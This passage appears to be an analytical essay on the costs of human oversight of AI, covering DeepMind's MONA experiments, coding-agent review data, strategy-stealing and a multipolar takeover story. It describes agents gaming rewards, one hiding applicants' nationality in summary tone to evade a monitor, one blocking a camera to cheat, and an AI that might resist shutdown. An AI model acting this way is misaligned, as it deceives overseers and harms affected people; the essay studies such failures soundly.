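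In the second environment, the agent summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicts the right decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

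The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, although a monitor that searched its summaries for nationality found almost nothing. The agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had little debt for her income, but for an English teacher with identical figures, it stressed how little money she had left. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made no real difference to its decisions.

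The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data DeepMind had released from this experiment. Ordinary training produced an agent that cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. But the researchers had calculated its approval ratings from a perfect solution, so its overseer already knew the best way to play.

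Training on results doesn't always lead to cheating. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding normally.

The two language-model experiments imply that approval training helps a company compete when cheating would hurt the company itself, but holds it back when cheating would hurt someone else. A software company whose AI learns to write worthless tests gets bad programs, so MONA would make it more competitive. A lender whose AI secretly uses nationality makes more accurate decisions, at least in this invented world, but harms the applicants. An honest lender would be right 70% of the time, while its rival would be right almost every time.

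None of the experiments includes a good plan that the overseer would fail to recognize, like the chaotic warehouse layout. The only reward MONA lost came from strategies the researchers considered cheating. The experiments therefore show that approval training can prevent some cheating that the overseer cannot detect, but they don't measure the loss that worries Byrnes.

### How far an agent can surpass its overseer

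Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well she would do if she took over immediately afterward. If her ratings are accurate and training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as she would have done alone. If she can instead forecast how well a perfect agent would do from that point on, MONA finds the best possible strategy.

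A driver's choice of route home illustrates both the gain and its limit. She wants to get home quickly and usually takes the main road, which takes 60 minutes.

| First road | Minutes on it | Her usual way home from there | Fastest way home from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| River road | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Hill road | 25 | 45 | 5 |

When an AI asks the driver to rate the three roads, she imagines driving her usual way afterward and expects the trip to take 60, 50 or 70 minutes. The AI takes the river road, which has the 50-minute estimate. At the end of it, she rates the possible turns again, the AI takes the best one, and the trip lasts 40 minutes, 20 fewer than her own route. The fastest route takes 30 minutes, but the AI never tries it because it starts on the hill road, which looks bad to her unless she already knows the next turn. An AI trained on arrival times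 would eventually find this route. The driver could also find it by thinking two turns ahead before rating the first road.

The paper's example of a plan that approval training would miss is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players, who at first thought it was a blunder but later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move.

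Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this was too pessimistic. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so the best human players might have rated it fairly highly even though they would not have played it. He thought some of the new openings that Go programs discovered were better examples. People could not at first see why these moves were good, but he said that in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves, looking about ten moves ahead was often enough to understand them.

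Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur and measuring how much stronger than the amateur it became. Lindner liked the idea, but his team had not tried it. The experiment would be unusually informative because Go games have objective results, which researchers could use to measure the program's strength but leave out of its training.

Lindner expected approval training to work well for research. He often recognizes a student's proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself, and he thought an agent trained on such judgments could become a much better researcher than he is. He thought it could be significantly superhuman and good enough to automate much useful work, including AI safety research, though he did not claim that it would match the best agent that training on outcomes could produce with a reliable reward.

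### Giving the overseer more foresight

Letting the overseer see what happens after each action is the obvious way to improve their ratings, but it would defeat the purpose of MONA because an agent that cheats successfully also produces results that look good. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the usual rating of each summary with the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it made a decision from that summary. The agent quickly went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries.

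Overseers can get help evaluating an action without trying it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, suggest asking the agent to explain itself, running a prediction market, or spending thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. Christiano's amplification is another possibility.

Better forecasts can also make the ratings less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. Filan pointed out that the danger arises when overseers can predict the good result but not how the agent will get it. They are safe if they don't see that a trick will pay off, or if they understand the whole trick. Lindner agreed, though he thought the dangerous case was less likely than either of the safe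 ones.

In most real jobs, nobody could supply perfect ratings like those in the camera game. Heath replaced them with the predictions of simple programs that had learned to tell intended behavior from cheating. His best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This gap may overstate the alignment tax, because he gave the agent only 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Most of his results also come from a single run. He notes, too, that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His experiment shows that learned ratings are harder to train on than perfect ones, but it can't show how well the agent would perform after longer training.

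Ratings also cost money. Suppose a developer divides an eight-hour task into one-hour steps and has people rate each step in 10,000 practice runs. At five minutes per rating and $60 an hour, the 80,000 ratings would cost $400,000, and a million runs would cost $40 million. A developer could have a language model do most of the rating, as DeepMind did, but the agent would learn the model's judgment instead of a person's. Lindner thought collecting the approval would probably cost more than MONA saves by simplifying the training calculations. He also noted that rating early steps can help an agent discover good strategies sooner, so it may need less practice.

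### When a computer can check the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, mainly by checking whether the model's final answers were right. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried rating the steps of its models' reasoning but abandoned this. It found that steps were hard to define and judge, and that models learned to exploit the program that rated the steps.

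This is good evidence that rewarding results works better than rating small steps when a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence against MONA, because MONA can be the same as rewarding results when the task is a single question. A step in MONA lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from the outside world. If a model reasons at length and then gives one answer, the whole attempt can count as one step, and the developer can reward it for being right. Lindner similarly says that ordinary training on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, because it typically rewards a single response.

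Training on judgment can also produce strong models when the judgment is reliable. In late 2025, DeepSeek trained a mathematics model with a grader that checked whether whole proofs were rigorous, because faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer. The model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But a proof contains everything a grader needs to judge it, while judging a business plan also requires information that isn't in the plan.

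MONA differs from ordinary training once an agent takes many actions and learns something from each. An agent that fixes software, for example, might open dozens of files and run the program repeatedly before it knows whether the fix works. Developers of such agents often add ratings of individual steps to rewards for outcomes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes rating progress at each step to speed up learning when outcome rewards are rare. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists methods that combine the two for writing code and querying databases. The DeepMind experiments suggest that such combinations won't prevent cheating over several steps, since the ordinary agents in those experiments also received ratings for their steps.

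Outcome rewards lose their advantage when the outcome is measured poorly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong enough training can lead a model to systematically exploit small flaws in its reward. If a company rewards its warehouse AI using a faulty counting system, training the AI harder would therefore make it worse.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's AI, because they think developers can still notice most cheating and correct the reward. They see it as a method to have ready for systems whose cheating people can't detect. MONA does not stop an agent from misleading the overseer with a single action, and it offers no guarantees, since an agent might pursue a long-term plan that its training never rewarded. Lindner said the team had hoped to test MONA on realistic tasks, but the agents available at the time were too weak to train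 that way.

### How large the steps can be

A developer can reduce the loss of performance by making the steps longer. In Lindner's example, the developer lets an agent work for an hour and judges whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. During that hour, the agent can use methods that nobody else understands. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

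The camera game shows why it is hard to choose how far ahead to let an agent plan. When the researchers changed the game so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, they could let it plan further ahead without it learning to cheat. They knew how many moves cheating required, but a developer training an agent for real work would have to guess.

Byrnes thinks the method would be uncompetitive even with large steps. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he considers letting an AI think for five hours, without access to the outside world, before it proposes an email. People would check some of its proposals and train it on their verdicts. He accepts that this would avoid rewarding the AI for gradually seizing power, but he expects the alignment tax to be very large and "potentially infinite" for AI advanced enough to be dangerous, meaning it might be unable to do anything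 important. His view depends on his expectation that such AI will learn much as a human brain does, and he says it may not apply to language models.

The evidence so far does not support the claim that approval training generally weakens agents that much. It produced a better programmer than outcome training did when the overseer's judgment was roughly right and the measure of success was flawed. When only the result shows whether a step was good, as with some openings in Go, approval training limits the agent to what its overseer can foresee, and the overseer needs help to foresee more. Outcome training should therefore have its greatest advantage in work with quick, reliable results, such as mathematics and much of programming.

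The results of a ten-year company plan arrive too late to train on. To reward outcomes, a developer would have to use a simulation or someone's forecast, and the forecast would have the same weakness as an overseer's approval. An agent trained on the outcomes of short tasks would still be ahead if that training also made it better at long ones.

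## What deployed agents show about the cost of human checking

An agent's owner has to decide how often a person should check its work, however the agent was trained. Gwern and Dai expected human involvement to put the owner at a disadvantage. By 2026, enough companies were using agents for researchers to measure some of this disadvantage, mostly in programming. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface for developers. Programs are unusually easy to test, which helps people catch an agent's mistakes but also helps the agent catch its own.

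### From approving to interrupting

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and its permission settings determine which actions need approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. The user can let it edit files without asking but require approval for commands, approve certain commands in advance, or turn off the requests. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the approval time for a job with twelve edits and eight commands, five of which only run tests, would add up as follows.

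| Setting | Approvals | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Edit files without asking | 8 | 4 minutes |
| Edit files and run tests without asking | 3 | 90 seconds |
| Never ask | 0 | None |

The three approvals may protect the user nearly as well as the twenty, if they cover the commands that delete data or publish the program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar range of settings and can also confine the agent to one project folder, which limits the damage it can do without taking up anyone's time.

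Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks that experienced users stop approving individual actions and instead watch for problems.

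That is plausible, but only very heavy users could reach 750 sessions in the five months the data cover, and they may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning. Everyone also starts with a strict default setting, so some of the change is people discovering the other settings. Even the experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became slightly shorter. The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them, but it sells agents and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Better software and more ambitious users could also have lengthened the turns.

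When Anthropic's staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic released stronger models during those months, and stronger models need less help, so these figures don't show that leaving Claude alone improved its work.

Anthropic's data on its customers' agents gives some support to the critics' prediction that supervision would decline. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these estimates and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, even though a mistake in a complex task may be harder to notice later.

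Claude makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. This is close to what Seth Herd meant by "do what I mean and check", although Anthropic could not tell whether Claude asked at the right moments.

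Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data support the claim about friction but provide little evidence about safety, because the company did not compare how often things went wrong under different settings. A better argument against approving everything is that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 30 seconds per approval, a person would spend an average of 24 seconds per 100 actions approving only the irreversible ones, compared with 50 minutes approving them all. Someone would still have to identify the irreversible actions in advance, and an agent can do serious harm with reversible ones, for example by changing a figure in the accounts that a manager relies on the next day.

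### How much work people delegate

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

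An agent with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, so the horizon doesn't show that the agent can safely do such tasks unchecked. If the agent were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. With a 16-hour horizon, the limit would be about fourteen minutes.

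Companies are delegating a lot of work to AI anyway. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its main programs in May. In September, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude led. Neither figure includes the time people spent checking Claude's work.

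OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. At the August rate, a researcher who did nothing but check agent work would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning remains a minimal part of what the agents write.

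Users of Claude Code divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the important decisions in each of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions.

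Herd proposed that people supervise at a higher level as AI improves, and they seem to be doing so, but they are still closely involved. A Claude Code user typically gives a new instruction after the agent has taken about ten actions, whereas in the earlier example of Christiano's 1% budget, a person checked one action in 5,000. An instruction is not always a check, but it gives the person a chance to see what the agent has done.

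### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

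Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes, they attributed a gain of about 46% to AI at the level of use reached by April. Their estimates of the average gain over the whole period ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers consider its results an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

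The company's pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
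| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed still rose ninefold. The extra reviews were mostly superficial. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Having fewer human reviews doesn't seem to have led to many obvious mistakes at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the missing reviews had been catching many serious errors, the company would probably have undone more changes. This is good evidence for Gwern's view that owners can drop many human checks without losing much.

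It is weaker evidence that they can do without checks, because AI reviewers took over at the same time. The measures also miss undiscovered security holes and programs that are slowly becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out these problems.

The remaining human reviews also caused delay. Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developers' other changes, even after adjusting for the size of the change. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, who did not get faster.

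### Reviewers with AI assistants

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among respondents who compared reviewing before and after their colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% now found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One developer said that colleagues in a hurry wanted an approval rather than a review.

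Checking also becomes harder when the author can't explain the work. Nearly half of the developers said this happened more often than before, and about a quarter said less often. Another developer described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail almost all the time. Reviewers had spent time checking the fix, but the team noticed the fault only after merging it.

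The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Eight hours a week at $60 an hour comes to about $2,080 a month. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer who submitted code used $856 worth of Claude Code in April 2026. These figures suggest that human checking can easily cost more than the AI it checks, although they come from different companies and people reviewed one another's code long before AI.

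Reviewers can use AI themselves, and most of the developers in the survey did. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. However, Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The AI may still have helped, since the developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to use it. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who were struggling may have been keener to reply.

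This is a crude version of amplification, Christiano's plan for keeping overseers ahead of the AI they oversee. At this company, the assistants have made reviewers better at their job, but other AI has increased their workload at least as quickly.

The developers have responded by being more selective. Of those who compared their work before and after AI, 71% said they now focused more on questions such as what a change is for and whether its design makes sense. They found it most helpful to have time and support from the company for reviewing, and to have authors and software deal with routine faults before a reviewer saw the code. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and instructs its agents that people must not review their code, while Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, requires a person to review every change.

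### From written code to released software

Writing code faster is of little use if the product doesn't reach anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on a task alone.

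Developers who had adopted all three tools made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. This comparison is slightly unfair to autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the economists calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore comes from the other two tools, which increased commits by 140%. The gap between commits and releases is still large, but it doesn't show that autonomous agents are any worse at increasing releases.

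Demirer and colleagues interpret the gap as a human bottleneck. In their model, each stage of production combines what comes from the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to the economists' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Suppose X and H both start at 1. If AI doubles X and people do no more than before, output rises by only 21%. A tenfold increase in X raises output by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. Human work therefore limits output, as it does under Amdahl's law.

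But the human effort here includes testing, polishing and deciding what is worth releasing, as well as approval. Mert Demirer told Eastwood that people do some of these tasks because AI is not good at them. A company that stopped asking for approval would still have to do this work, so the difference between 180% and 30% doesn't measure the effect of approval alone.

A shortage of releases also doesn't seem to be the only thing limiting the value of the extra code. The number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise, and more of them failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional applications were poor, or people need more time to discover them. If they were poor, removing the people who decide what to release would mainly produce more software that people don't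 want.

### Where people still improve the work

OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks that it estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain results. Some tasks might have succeeded without the intervention, so the figure may overstate how often help was necessary.

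In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical information or corrected a mistake in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some other interruptions had nothing to do with the quality of the work, such as when users wanted to take the next step themselves.

The user's knowledge seems to matter even when Claude writes nearly all the code. Sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and 28–33% of the time when the user appeared to have at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts still succeeded by this standard. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript,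 so users might have looked less expert because their sessions were going badly.

Agents working without people do worst when nobody can define success in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents had written.

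The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They had consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same flaws the authors did. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings when they should have changed their approach.

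An experienced researcher who checked in after ten hours might have told an agent to use better data or return to the harder question. An hour's meeting would have added less than 1% to the six days, so this would fit within Christiano's budget. But Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such help would have saved either paper. Their experiment also had only two cases, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. A second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for long.

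In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, a person working with an AI did better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

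This fits what happened in advanced chess. It also suggests that human approval will become harmful at different times in different jobs, probably later in planning research than in fixing routine bugs. But these experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, and most involved single decisions with much weaker AI than today's agents. They also measured average performance, and a safety check that stops one disaster in 10,000 decisions can be worth having even if it makes the average decision slightly worse.

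### Why less approval is not proof of better work

A programmer who turns off approvals in the twenty-action job saves ten minutes, which is worthwhile if fixing any extra mistakes takes less time than that. The spread of automatic approval is therefore evidence that users think most approvals aren't worth their time, but not that agents do better work without them. Users may also ignore harm to other people, such as a customer whose data leaks because of a bug.

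The evidence supports Gwern and Dai's view that there is pressure to reduce human involvement, and that it begins well before AI surpasses people at the whole job. At the company that doubled its output, automated review overtook human review in less than a year. There is much less support for the claim that people already make agents' work worse. None of the studies of agents from 2025 and 2026 found this.

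Defenders of supervised AI can point out that the checks people are abandoning are mostly the least useful ones. A few well-chosen approvals, or a conversation during a long project, would slow the work very little. But the remaining checks help only if people take them seriously, and a reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment may not be doing so.

Companies could measure how much human checks help. The company in He and colleagues' study, for example, could randomly send some AI-written changes to human reviewers and others only to AI reviewers, then count the faults found in each group over the following year. It would also need to record the time spent on reviews and repairs.

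## Whether owners who delegate more displace owners who supervise

An owner can be right that its checks are worth having and still lose ground to rivals who check less. In this version of the objection, even if every AI follows instructions faithfully, owners who let theirs act without asking may outgrow owners who want to be asked. Wei Dai had worried that individual users would be tempted to drop burdensome deference, whereas here they drop it because their rivals have.

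The argument has four premises. Supervision costs something. Rivals can see or guess what an owner gains by dropping it. The gains compound, because a company that grows faster has more to invest the next year. Nobody can make the others keep supervising. If all four are true, owners who supervise will control less and less of the economy unless they stop supervising.

Suppose two owners start with $1 billion each. The one who supervises grows 20% a year, and the one who delegates grows 25%.

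| Year | Owner who supervises | Owner who delegates | Supervising owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| 5 | $2.5 billion | $3.1 billion | 45% |
| 10 | $6.2 billion | $9.3 billion | 40% |
| 20 | $38 billion | $87 billion | 31% |
| 50 | $9.1 trillion | $70 trillion | 11% |

After ten years, the careful owner has six times its starting wealth, but its rival is 50% larger. A software company could tolerate that gap, but a country might not be able to if its rival spent the difference on weapons. The result also depends heavily on the third premise. If dropping the checks gave an owner a one-time 10% increase in size without changing its growth rate, the careful owner's share would fall to 48% and stay there.

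Supervision can reduce growth by ruling out good plans as well as by taking time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano says that people who reject an AI's design for a particle accelerator because they can't follow its argument are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

Delegating is also risky. If each owner who delegates has a 2% chance every year of making a ruinous mistake, about 82 of 100 such owners survive ten years. Together they have $761 billion, compared with $619 billion for 100 owners who supervised and all survived. The delegating group falls behind only if the chance of ruin is more than 4% a year. But rivals will see the gains before they see the risk, and they will find it hard to tell whether the risk is above 4%. If ten owners try delegating and the true risk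 is 6% a year, there is still a better than even chance that none of them fails in the first year.

### Farmers, steamships and nuclear power

Competition has spread practices that few people would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

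Japan's rulers deliberately limited technology for centuries, until American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open to trade. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, describes how Japan then transformed itself within 15 years. Japan shows that a country can recover after falling far behind by copying its rivals, but it had to stop limiting technology to do so.

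Many practices have lasted even though they seem to put their users at a disadvantage. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably grow faster with more of it. He suspects such choices persist partly because people today are far richer than they need to be to stay alive, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out bad practices. He doubts either condition will last forever.

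He also thinks people could ignore competition if defense became much easier than attack. In the example, the careful owner can keep its $6.2 billion and continue its checks as long as the other owner cannot take its property, cut off its supplies or undersell it everywhere. Its shrinking share is dangerous mainly if the larger owner can use its size against it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

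If careful owners can copy whatever makes their rivals successful, they don't have to fall behind. Christiano explored this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games, such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

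Christiano applies a similar idea to control of the future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and able to use its methods. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI on average, so people should keep about 99%. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

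Strategy-stealing would answer part of the complaint that human judgment is slow. An AI whose goal is to cover the world with factories and an AI whose owners don't yet know what they want both need money, electricity and protection in the meantime. The owners can spend decades deciding what to do with their wealth while their AI competes at full speed. However, if the rival succeeds because it never waits for a person, an AI that copies its strategy can't wait either. The owners would keep their share of resources, but they might have to stop checking their AI's decisions.

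Christiano accepts that the assumption can fail in many ways, though most have little to do with how fast people think.

| Exception | Why people may be unable to copy the AI | Would faster human judgment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | People cannot get equally capable AI to work for them | Partly, if part of the cost is waiting for people |
| People are fragile | An AI can threaten their lives in ways they cannot threaten it | No |
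| People can be manipulated | An AI may change what they want | Only a little |
| Bargaining depends on values | An AI's goals may give it an advantage in negotiations | Partly, if an offer is urgent |
| Some strategies are reckless | An AI may take risks with human survival that people would refuse | No |
| People care less about the distant future | They spend resources that an AI would save | No |

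In the discussion that followed, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That is a failure of judgment, and people would be more likely to make it if they were in more of a hurry.

Dai thought strategy-stealing conflicted with the idea of an AI that defers to its user, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially when other AIs are ready to exploit those mistakes. Dai also argued that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad preferences, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable.

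Dai complained that Christiano seemed to use narrow preferences when arguing that his designs were safe and much broader ones when arguing that they were competitive. In Christiano's earlier writing, for example, a narrow value learner works out that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that he meant such systems as steps in training. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgment of which resources were useful would take into account everything a rival knew. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on amplification, his plan for giving the overseer help from many AI assistants, and nobody has shown that amplification can make the overseer that capable.

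An AI that serves the preferences its user would have after long thought may also conclude that the user would not really want to shut it down, and resist when they try. Christiano thought that an AI which understood people well and judged its own confidence accurately would be right about this on average. That may be true, but an owner who relies on the AI's prediction gives up the power to overrule it when it is wrong.

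### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that competition could remove people from control even if no single person or machine intended it. His story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and trade more with one another, until those in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing form a "production web" that can operate without any outside company. Software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

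People benefit at first from plentiful, cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

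Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves to keep up. The fastest version takes a few years. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, one company that insists on supervision will not change where the economy is going.

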